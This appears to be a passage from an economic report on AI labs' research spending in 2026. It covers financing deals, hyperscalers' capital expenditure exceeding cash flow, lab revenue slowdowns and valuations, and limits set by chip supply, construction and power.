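One later deal supports Epoch AI's conclusion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia* describes a $63 billion follow-up deal in which Broadcom guaranteed a little under three-quarters of the financing, compared with about 85% in the first deal. Lenders lent roughly $16 billion without a guarantee, about three times as much as in the first deal.

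The same article reports that since early August, lenders have become more sceptical of AI borrowers with low credit ratings. That month Nvidia signed an agreement with investment firms to raise $500 billion for its customers, though the firms had not promised to raise any money. Nvidia capped its guarantees at 25% of a project's cost, but lenders wanted more protection. People familiar with the talks expected no deal before 2027.

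Nvidia then became more cautious. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, and his interim successor, Colette Kress, said the company was "rigorously evaluating" future guarantees. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Days as an Open Checkbook for the AI Economy Are Numbered* cites an estimate by the bank UBS that a pullback could take $50 billion or more out of the market. That is less than 7% of what the hyperscalers plan to spend this year, but the loss would fall mainly on smaller cloud companies with weak credit. AI labs rent from these companies as well as from the hyperscalers. One of them, the British company Nscale, was still looking for backers for a $45 billion data center meant for Anthropic.

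Suppliers also cannot keep increasing their guarantees indefinitely. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts for AI labs through 2028. If each gigawatt cost as much as the first, the chips would cost about $690 billion. Guaranteeing three-quarters of that would make Broadcom responsible for more than $500 billion of debt, though that debt would shrink as labs paid off earlier loans.

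Epoch AI's conclusion therefore holds for a lab with Anthropic's revenue and a strong supplier willing to back most of the debt, but it is less convincing for labs or cloud companies without both. Lending problems would also take time to affect research budgets. Anthropic's $34.5 billion arrives in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the chips are delivered, so a freeze on new loans in late 2026 would mainly reduce the compute available in 2027 and 2028.

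### The hyperscalers' cash

The independent labs and those inside Alphabet and Meta depend on the hyperscalers' ability to keep building. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined planned capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion for 2026, up from about $640 billion in January's plans. Including Oracle, the total is above $750 billion.

For years these companies paid for their data centers out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests any. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that this would become impossible around the third quarter of that year, when capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow. It fitted trends to three years of quarterly accounts and found that capital expenditure was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%.

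*Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion they generated in operating cash flow. Spending had never exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. In the third quarter alone, Binance Research counted $230 billion of spending against $199 billion of cash. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that spending first exceeded cash flow in the second quarter, which is within the range Epoch AI gave when it varied its method.

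Alphabet and Meta crossed earlier than their own trends implied. Amazon crossed roughly when its trend implied, and Microsoft still has a surplus. The third-quarter figures below are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Difference | When Epoch AI's trend had spending overtake cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 | Mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | First quarter of 2027 |
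| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 | Third quarter of 2028 |

Alphabet had already run a deficit in the second quarter, its first in 22 years as a public company (Cai and Sriram, 2026, *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*). A $5.2 billion European Union fine enlarged its third-quarter deficit (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*), but it would have run one anyway. Microsoft's surplus is also shrinking, and the company expects to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter (Ehsan, 2026, *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*).

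The companies first made up the difference by buying back fewer of their own shares. Buybacks fell from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion in the same period of 2026, so there is little left to cut. They then turned to outside investors. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter, and in October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first sale in dollars since 2017. Meta's plan to raise $97.5 billion from shares is uncertain because about $60 billion would come from a program it has not committed to carrying out (Meta, 2026).

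If both trends continued for another year, the five companies would spend about $390 billion in the third quarter of 2027 and generate about $245 billion in cash. They would need to cover the gap of almost $150 billion from savings or outside investors. 王 reports that the credit rating agency S&P expects six large companies, including SpaceX, to run deficits in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. That recovery requires capital expenditure to slow sharply or AI revenue to grow much faster than cash flow has so far.

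Alphabet could keep funding research at its AI lab even if data center construction slowed. It generates about $170 billion of operating cash a year at its third-quarter rate, and a research budget as large as OpenAI's, at $34 billion to $45 billion, would take about a fifth to a quarter of that. Alphabet could free up money for research by building less capacity for cloud customers, although it would give up some of its fastest-growing revenue.

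SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, has less financial room. It plans $88.1 billion in capital expenditure in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. An affiliate of Apollo is buying chips to lease to SpaceX in a deal with about $40 billion in payments.

### Whether the spending needs AGI

Investors are covering these deficits because they expect AI to earn far more later. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), David Cahn, an investor at Sequoia Capital, responded to proposals for 100 or even 250 gigawatts of AI data centers. He argued that some of the spending makes sense only if AGI arrives. He thought Microsoft and Amazon were mostly investing to deploy existing models, while Oracle, Meta and the cloud company CoreWeave were betting on AGI.

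Cahn compared two probabilities. One is the chance of AGI that would justify the spending, and the other is the chance that scientific evidence supports. He believed the first was rising while the second was falling. The first follows from a simple formula:

p = (I − N) ÷ (A − N)

Suppose a $1 trillion investment would earn back $600 billion without AGI and $3 trillion with it. To expect to break even, investors must believe that AGI has at least a 17% chance of arriving. If the investment would earn back $900 billion without AGI, they need only a 5% chance, and if it would earn back $1 trillion or more, they don't need AGI at all. Revenue growth therefore weakens Cahn's argument even if AGI comes no closer.

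Revenue has grown greatly since Cahn put ChatGPT's annualized revenue at more than $12 billion and Anthropic's at more than $5 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. It also reports that the two companies were growing at least about as fast as any company of their size ever has. The total is somewhat inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

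You and Bye do not expect the two labs' revenue to keep tripling every year, since at that rate it would be as large as today's world economy in about six years. But they argue that if revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if models stop improving then.

That would pay for some of the plans Cahn questioned, but not all. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, so a hundred gigawatts would cost $3.8 trillion to build. To recover that over five years and cover running costs, the owners would need about $850 billion a year before interest or profit, most of the revenue of a trillion-dollar industry. At 250 gigawatts, they would need $2.1 trillion a year. The real figures would be somewhat lower, because the buildings last longer than the chips.

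Whether AI can earn that much depends on what it replaces. *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that Pat Grady, another Sequoia partner, told a university's investment committee in September 2026 that the market was the $10 trillion to $20 trillion spent on services, rather than the $650 billion spent on software. The $850 billion needed for 100 gigawatts is more than all software spending but only 4% to 9% of services spending.

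So the spending requires AI that can do a meaningful part of paid service work, which is less than AGI as defined here. Sequoia sets an even lower bar for AGI, which Grady dated to November 2025, when Anthropic's coding agents began doing long tasks by themselves. Sequoia also profits when investors value AI companies highly, so its market estimate deserves some scepticism.

### How valuations affect research budgets

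Expectations about AGI affect research long before anyone knows whether they are right, because they set the price at which labs can sell shares. To raise $30 billion, a lab valued at $900 billion before the sale has to give new investors about 3% of the company, compared with about 23% if it is valued at $100 billion.

A low enough price can stop research that would have paid off. Suppose a lab's owners believe it is worth V, and a research program that costs C would add B to its value. They sell shares to pay for the program when the market values the lab at P. Afterwards, they own P ÷ (P + C) of a lab worth V + B. They gain from the sale only if

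P ÷ V > C ÷ B

Suppose the owners think the lab is worth $600 billion, and $30 billion of research would add $40 billion to its value. If investors also value the lab at $600 billion, the owners gain almost $10 billion by selling shares to fund the research. If investors value it at $200 billion, the owners lose about $43 billion, because they give up too much of the company. They would rather not sell at any market value below $450 billion, even though the research is equally productive at any share price. Real owners would accept a somewhat lower price, because a lab that stops research soon loses customers.

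Rising valuations make funding easier for a lab's backers too. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, nearly twice its operating income, mostly because its stake in Anthropic had become more valuable. The gain brought in no cash, but it raised Amazon's earnings per share. Investors watch that figure much more closely than cash flow, according to a JPMorgan specialist quoted by Murugaboopathy. Higher earnings can support a backer's share price and make it easier to raise money for more AI investment. If Anthropic's value fell, Amazon would have to report losses instead.

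A fall in Nvidia's share price has already limited its financial support for an AI lab. After the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio data center, Nvidia's shares fell 5% the next day, cutting its market value by $250 billion, although nothing about OpenAI's research had changed. Nvidia then halved its initial commitment.

High expectations for AI can also make raising money more expensive. In a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, Wachter and Wachter estimate that AI would bring average long-term growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk. In their model, this raises safe interest rates by about half a percentage point and the extra return that shareholders demand by about 3 points. If shareholders had previously wanted 10% a year, these increases would cut the present value of a profit ten years away by about 27%.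 Larger expected profits could make up for this, but a lab whose profits were delayed and no larger would find it harder to raise money.

Investors can also keep funding AI while they expect prices to fall. At an AI conference in November 2026, 80% of those who answered a poll by Newcomer, a technology newsletter, thought the industry was in a bubble that would probably deflate in 2027 or later. Almost all were still optimistic about Anthropic's upcoming stock listing. Funding from such investors could disappear quickly once they think the fall has begun.

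A drop in valuations would hurt OpenAI much more than Anthropic. Anthropic held $131 billion in mid-2026 and its revenue nearly covers its costs, so it could keep paying for research for some time without new investors. OpenAI is projected to burn about $45 billion in 2026, at least as much as its estimated research spending. If outside money stopped and its savings ran out, it could serve its customers but pay for almost no research. OpenAI accounts for about 60% of the two companies' combined research spending, so investors' confidence in it could determine whether that total keeps growing.

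## Telling a real slowdown from a scare: the autumn of 2026

Investors lost some confidence in AI in the autumn of 2026. Growth slowed at the leading labs, prices fell, and technology shares dropped for weeks. Kyle Rodda, an analyst at Capital.com, blamed the sell-off on fears that weak AI revenue would "lead to a pullback in investment", according to Reuters' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. Investors had similar fears in January 2025, but research spending kept rising.

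### The false alarm of January 2025

That month DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released a model that came close to the leading ones and cost much less. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one trading day, according to Freedom Bunker's *It’s Very Clear In The Data* (2026), because investors expected cheaper AI to reduce spending on chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded on social media with "Jevons paradox strikes again!" In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons had argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal, because people would keep finding new uses for cheaper power.

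Spending is price times volume, so either side could have been right. If the price falls by a fraction d, spending rises only if volume grows to more than 1 ÷ (1 − d) times its old level. To keep spending level, use must rise by about 11% after a 10% price cut, double after a 50% cut, and reach ten times its old level after a 90% cut.

Over the next year, use grew by more than enough to offset falling prices. Ramp, a corporate card company, can see what tens of thousands of American businesses pay for AI. Labs bill most business use by the token, a fragment of text, and Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) found that average monthly spending on tokens had grown 13-fold since January 2025. People in the industry had confidently predicted that this spending would level off as prices fell. Ramp may have gained customers in the meantime, which would inflate the figure, but OpenAI's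 research spending also rose steeply in 2025.

A smaller scare followed in autumn 2025. Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025) reported that the share of businesses paying for AI had slipped to 43.8% in September, its second decline that year, and argued that the leading indicator of a bursting bubble would be businesses stopping their spending. The share had reached 56.8% by October 2026. It was also a poor guide to spending, because a company that pays $20 a month counts the same as one that pays $2 million.

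### Flat spending by businesses

The first warning in 2026 came from Ramp's data on dollar spending. Its customers' token spending rose 42% in July but only 1.5% over August and September combined, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*. Eric Glyman, one of Ramp's two chief executives, said in November that "Jevons paradox broke".

Glyman suggested that the slowdown happened because much of the work businesses buy AI for, perhaps including accounting, no longer needs a smarter model. If he is right, the return on research falls even while AI use keeps growing, because a lab earns back its research spending only if customers pay more for better models. He added that the slowdown might be temporary.

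The apparent size of the slowdown depends heavily on the dates compared. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) found that spending rose 1.65% from September to October, whereas UA.News reports a rise of 8.9% between September 23 and October 23. The table extends each rate over a year.

| Period in 2026 | Growth in spending | Multiple after a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| July | 42% in one month | 67 |
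| August and September | 1.5% in two months | 1.09 |
| September 23 to October 23 | 8.9% in one month | 2.8 |
| October compared with September | 1.65% in one month | 1.22 |

The last two rows cover many of the same weeks, and they probably differ because one starts from a weak point in late September and the other compares whole months. A research budget growing at the lower rate would only just avoid counting as levelled off, while one growing at the higher rate would nearly triple. Neither month is a sound basis for a forecast.

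Ramp's figures for its heaviest users are even less steady. These companies matter most because 1% of businesses account for 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that the top 1% had cut their spending per employee by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. But Ramp had first put the July figure at about $7,400, and later raised it to $9,873 after counting more AI vendors. Together, the revisions raised the July figure by a third, more than three times the percentage drop that worried investors. By October the top 1% were spending about $10,200 per employee, above the July peak.

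The slowdown in spending was still real. Ramp at first suspected that engineers' summer holidays had caused it. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* rejected that explanation because customers had used more tokens over the same months, and attributed most of the slowdown to falling prices. In October the average price per token fell 21% in a month while spending rose 1.65%, so token use must have grown by nearly 30%, just enough to offset the lower prices.

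Optimists expect AI agents that work unattended to make AI use grow much faster. Ramp's economists looked for such agents by comparing weekday and weekend use, as Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) describes. Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of ordinary card payments. The economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI work. The test is not decisive, because an influx of ordinary office users would also lower Sunday's share, even if agents were doing more work than before.

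Ramp's data also leaves out consumers and foreign companies, because its customers are American businesses. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support teams' share grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, which suggests that new uses are appearing, but Ramp expects that work to go to cheaper models.

A fall in customers' spending would reduce Anthropic's revenue almost at once, because about 80% of it in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from metered use rather than flat subscriptions. Research spending would fall much later, probably only when Anthropic next had to decide how much compute to order. The company cannot cancel a large part of its compute contracts, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026), and chips that customers don't want can go to research.

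### Price cuts

The labs had been cutting prices since the summer. In July, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by 80% and the next one up by 20%. In September it launched GPT-6 Sol at half the price of the model it replaced. In November both companies released their strongest new models at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than the models before them, according to Willison (2026). Google's introductory rate for its two largest Gemini 4 models, however, was due to double on December 1.

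Fortune (2026) reports that the average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by September. This drop overstates the price cuts, because customers were also moving to cheaper models. The strongest models' share of token use fell from about 53% to 45% between early August and September, which fits Glyman's argument that many buyers no longer need the best model. In October, though, the strongest models' share of spending rose slightly, from 67.7% to 69.5%.

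A price cut can mean that a model has become cheaper to run, or that a lab is giving up profit to keep its customers. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presented the July cuts as efficiency gains passed on to customers. Gross margin is the way to tell the two apart. Suppose a lab charges $100 for work that costs it $15 to run, which is about Anthropic's margin in the first half of the year. If it cuts the price by 20% and its costs don't change, its gross profit falls from $85 to $65, and it needs 31% more use to make up the difference. A lab whose costs are $67, about OpenAI's margin in 2025, would see its gross profit fall from $33 to $13 and would need two and a half times the use. A price war therefore damages a low-margin lab's funding far more, even when every lab makes the same cut.

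Anthropic disclosed that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, Nolan reports. Without them, and with the same use, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%, so price cuts explain only a small part of Anthropic's slowdown. Price cuts reduce gross profit immediately, but the company's spending on compute rose in the third quarter.

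### Slower revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. The slowdown looks smaller in dollars. Revenue rose by about $6.8 billion and then by $5.4 billion, so the amount added fell by about a fifth. The slowdown is still real, because another quarter of 144% growth would have added more than $16 billion.

A shortage of computing capacity, more than weak demand, may have held back Anthropic's sales. The company was buying expensive short-term compute that quarter, which it would not have done with idle machines. It had not published its October revenue when it filed these results (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, 2026), so investors could not tell whether growth was recovering.

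Anthropic showed no sign of cutting research. Its compute bill rose by more than $4 billion between the second and third quarters, and its headcount had grown about 170% in a year, according to Financial Express. Both figures cover the whole company, but spending on research compute could have fallen only if spending on other compute rose by more than the total increase.

OpenAI's slowdown is more worrying. The Wall Street Journal reported in early December that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. The article, carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), attributes the stall largely to the weak launch of GPT-6.2. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's investors, fell by as much as 10%.

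Two flat months can naturally follow a very good quarter. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose more than 70% in the third quarter, helped by the launch of GPT-6 in September. Even with a flat October and November, it grew at a rate of about 3.6-fold a year from the end of June to the end of November. Annualized revenue is also volatile, because it adds active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent use, and developers try out a new model heavily when it is released.

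A longer stall would be serious. OpenAI has told investors to expect $105 billion of revenue in 2027. If revenue stayed at $50 billion, the $55 billion shortfall would exceed OpenAI's entire estimated research spending in 2026. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which would last almost three years at 2026's projected cash burn. Flat revenue and growing compute contracts would make it burn cash much faster, so the stall could force cuts sooner, though probably not within a few months.

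OpenAI could change its research before it runs short of money. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that its executives had told staff to treat revenue growth as their "North Star" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users*). OpenAI had made a similar shift the previous winter, moving resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, according to ten current and former employees cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Researchers have to apply for computing credits, and those outside the language model teams often got too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute and investment.

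That episode changed which research OpenAI paid for, but its total research spending probably still rose substantially in 2026. Commercial pressure could do the same again without lowering the total. A fall in the total would not prove that money was short either, because OpenAI might choose to do less research. Its chief scientist called for a slowdown in AI research in September (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown*).

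### Falling shares and smaller valuations

Alphabet's shares had a record fall on October 29, losing nearly $500 billion in market value. The main cause was the company's search business, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Advertising sales on search and similar services grew at their slowest pace in five quarters, and the company admitted that it earns less from searches in AI Mode, a version of Google Search built around AI. Sales at its cloud business, which sells computing for AI, more than doubled.

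The fall therefore reflected investors' doubts about Google's advertising at least as much as their doubts about AI. Alphabet pays for research largely out of its own cash, so a lower share price does not directly reduce Google DeepMind's funding. A lasting decline in search profits would, but probably over years. Alphabet doesn't publish the lab's research budget, so outsiders could not see whether it changed, but the company kept its plan to invest up to $205 billion in 2026.

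Expected valuations of the labs fell in the same weeks. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's potential valuation had dropped from $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion. OpenAI lowered its target valuation in its funding round from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI shifts valuation to $1.25 trillion as funding talks near final stage* (Ghaffary and Torrence, 2026) notes that investors had valued the company at $852 billion in March. The lower target was still 47% above that.

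The size of OpenAI's round is more informative than its price. Raising $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of $1.4 trillion means the existing owners give up less than 0.2% more of the company. But OpenAI had wanted $30 billion, and CNA's *OpenAI cuts funding target by $10 billion, FT reports* says investors reduced their planned investments. OpenAI was still struggling to close the smaller round in early December. The missing $10 billion is less than its third-quarter operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including pay in shares. OpenAI can absorb that once, but if investors kept refusing for a year, it would have to draw down its savings to pay for research.

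### Anthropic's listing and the hyperscalers' plans

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, during the sell-off. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion, the largest listing ever. Anthropic sold about 956 million of those shares, so it received about $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). It sold another $26 billion of shares privately.

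Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, according to a PitchBook analyst quoted by The National. The private money is weaker evidence of confidence, because Anthropic's chip and data center suppliers, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, led the investment, and they gain when the company buys more computing.

Whether Anthropic's listing beat expectations depends on which shares are counted. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, the company was worth $1.27 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.75 trillion counting promised shares too. The same choice could turn an apparent fall in valuation into a rise. Over the next two weeks, the price dropped below $83 and then climbed to about $120, without any known change in the company's research plans.

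Anthropic's cash matters more to its research than its valuation does. The Irish Times puts its cash after the listing at about $230 billion, more than three times the commitments due in the next 12 months. The company indicated that this was probably its last share sale for the foreseeable future, so a later fall in its share price would not easily stop its research. Anthropic could still choose to spend less, but a shortage of funds is now unlikely to make it cut back in 2027.

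The hyperscalers also kept their 2026 spending plans after the October results. Amazon still expected to invest about $220 billion, and Microsoft and Meta made no reductions. This was limited evidence against a slowdown, because the five largest had already spent about three-quarters of the year's planned total by the end of September, and companies rarely cancel buildings that are nearly finished. Their plans for 2027 will be better evidence.

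### Indicators ranked from most to least direct

1. Research compute is the most direct, because a fall in it is a cut in research rather than a sign of one. Outsiders should look for a fall over at least two quarters, since a lab can lend chips to customers for a few weeks.
2. Research hiring is the next most direct. A lab can freeze it within weeks, whereas it signs compute contracts years ahead, so a planned cut may appear here first. Total headcount is a rough substitute, since it includes sales staff.
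3. New compute contracts, and cancellations of old ones, show how much capacity a lab expects to need one to three years later. Anthropic's right to leave its SpaceXAI deal at 90 days' notice makes that contract especially worth watching from early 2027.
4. Cash compared with yearly losses shows how long a lab can continue if revenue disappoints. It gives a limit on time, and says little about what the lab will choose to do.
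5. Lab revenue and gross margin affect the next round of compute orders. Two or three weak quarters, with margins falling as well, would be much stronger evidence than one weak quarter or a flat two months after a launch.
6. Customer spending and token prices can change months before a lab reports its revenue, but they come from partial samples, and prices mean little without the volume of use.
7. Funding rounds and hyperscalers' spending plans affect what labs could afford in later years. The amount investors actually commit is a better guide than the valuation.
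8. Share prices are the least direct. They change every day with interest rates, advertising sales and investors' moods, and mostly affect research when a company needs to sell shares or its backers become unwilling to lend support.

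## Finding the limits set by chips, power, law and restraint

A lab with productive research and plenty of cash still needs chips, buildings and electricity to spend the money on. Governments or the lab's own managers may also decide that it should slow down.

### How soon the labs could run out of chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their computing power faster than chipmakers have increased supply because other companies used most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025 at about 16 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, or 12 million if buyers take six months to install chips instead of three. In September Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1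 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The five therefore had roughly 40% to 50% of the total, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18% to 24%.

The supply of computing power is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024, down from about six in 2023. The total capacity sold so far has grown at nearly the same rate, multiplying by 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

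If a group of labs has a share s of all compute and multiplies its own by g each year while the world's supply multiplies by w, the group will be using all of it after

t = ln(1 ÷ s) ÷ ln(g ÷ w) years

With w at 2.5, the formula gives these times:

| Share at the start | Years if the labs grow 4 times a year | Years if they grow 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (OpenAI and Anthropic, low estimate) | 3.6 | 9.4 |
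| 25% | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| 38% (all five labs, low estimate) | 2.1 | 5.3 |

The labs would feel the shortage well before then, because Google's advertising systems, Meta's feeds and thousands of cloud customers also need chips. If other users keep half the supply, a group that starts with a quarter of it would reach its ceiling in a year and a half at fourfold growth, or in just under four years at threefold. Epoch AI noted in May that the hourly price of renting a chip had already risen about 30% that year, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause.

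Chipmakers also respond to demand. The computing power of the Google TPU chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That quarter's shipments exceeded OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. One supplier's best quarter doesn't change the industry's trend, but it makes the 2.5 figure a poor guide to how much factories could produce if the labs paid for more.

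### Dollars and computing power

The growth rates given earlier for the labs, fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, are in dollars, while those for chips are in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a lab that triples its spending gets about 3.9 times the computing power at market prices. OpenAI's computing power did grow about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. The table's fourfold column therefore applies to OpenAI, even though its spending grows threefold.

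The price of computing power also varies between chips. Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025 imply that a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 2.5 times as much raw speed as one spent on Nvidia's GB300. A lab that moved its work from Nvidia's chips to Google's could therefore do more computation while spending less.

This conversion changes the expected effect of a chip shortage on research spending. Suppose the labs reach the ceiling on their share, so their computing power can grow only as fast as supply, at 2.5 times a year. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the labs' spending would still grow about 1.9 times a year, and faster if a shortage pushed prices up. For spending growth to fall to 20%, supply growth would have to drop to about 1.6 times a year. A ceiling on the labs' share would therefore slow them considerably without meeting the definition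 of levelling off.

Supply growth could fall that far if the companies that buy chips stopped raising their budgets. Even then, the effect would take years, because labs rent from the whole installed stock of chips and each year's purchases add to it. At present growth rates, about 60% of all AI computing power is less than a year old. If world spending on chips stayed flat from next year, and labs kept the same share of compute and the same split between research and customers, the rental value of the machines they use would rise by about 37% in the first year, 21% in the second, 13% in the third and 9% in the fourth. Growth in research spending would therefore not have been below 20% for two years until the end of the fourth year. The calculation ignores chips wearing out, which would make this happen sooner, and any price rises, which would delay it.

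### Construction times

A lab that wants much more compute than anyone has built must wait for construction. Epoch AI lists what each scale of investment requires and how long a lab must wait for it.

| Compute investment | What the lab needs | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1–2 years |
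| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale therefore adds roughly a year. This delay matters because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold step and see how much revenue the resulting models generate before deciding on the next, so longer build times postpone each decision.

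Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute when its stock was growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer waits move the date to about 2035. A rough reconstruction gives nearly the same answer. About three 2.2-fold increases make a tenfold one, so if the first takes a year and each later one takes a third of a year longer than the one before, growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little over nine years instead of a little over five.

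On those assumptions, OpenAI's compute would still be growing by about a third a year as the cost of its cluster neared $1 trillion. Growth wouldn't fall below 20% until the cluster cost tens of trillions of dollars, which no one could pay. So construction times would delay AI progress a good deal but would not, on their own, make spending level off.

The slowdown that Epoch AI expected "soon" has not appeared yet. The estimate rests on OpenAI's spending up to mid-2025, and the company later planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, to about $50 billion. Epoch AI also found that the size of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. Builders can sometimes move much faster than the table suggests. SpaceXAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, though Meta expects its Hyperion site to take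 four to five years, until late 2029 or 2030.

The projects behind the recent records needed new buildings. The longest waits are for new chip factories, and they apply to the sums that labs are only now committing. Labs can avoid part of the wait by ordering years ahead, as Anthropic has done. But a lab that orders five years of compute has to guess its revenue five years out, which brings back Amodei's problem.

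### Power, memory and local opposition

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state uses, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

The price of electricity is unlikely to stop a lab. By Epoch AI's figures for a one-gigawatt data center, with construction costs spread over five years, doubling every running cost, including power, would raise the total yearly cost by only about 11%. AI companies can outbid most other users of electricity. But they can't easily get new power plants quickly, since the largest American ones have taken two to six years to build.

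Local opposition also tends to delay projects. When residents block a site, the developer usually goes elsewhere and loses a year or two. Permits can take longer than construction. Federal environmental reviews in the United States took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects them to matter less under the present government. Opposition would limit overall spending only if many regions refused at once.

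Memory chips are a different kind of limit because their price changes how much computing a dollar buys. An August headline linked in 李's *AI开发放缓=资本开支见顶？* gives a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that memory will take 68% of the main cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2027. That seems very high, given what processors and buildings cost, and would require an enormous rise in memory prices. But it is plausible that memory's share will grow. Labs and the cloud companies they rent from would then pay more each year for machines that were barely faster, and research spending would keep rising while experiments stopped growing.

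### The size of the economy

Total capital expenditure on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of world output and 3% of US output. Once the labs could no longer take chips from other users, fourfold growth in their compute would need this total to more than double every year. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

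Research spending starts from a much lower base, an estimated $55 billion to $72 billion in 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Tripling every year would bring that to $1.5 trillion to $1.9 trillion in 2029, more than everyone now spends on AI data centers and chips. Doubling every year would bring it to about $1 trillion in 2030. Growth of 20% a year would bring it to only $114 billion to $149 billion in 2030, which a world economy of more than $100 trillion could easily afford.

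The economy is therefore too small to sustain the present growth rate beyond about the end of the decade, but it could support growth of 30%, 50% or even 80% a year for some years after that. Investors could lose patience much sooner, in which case spending would level off for lack of financing.
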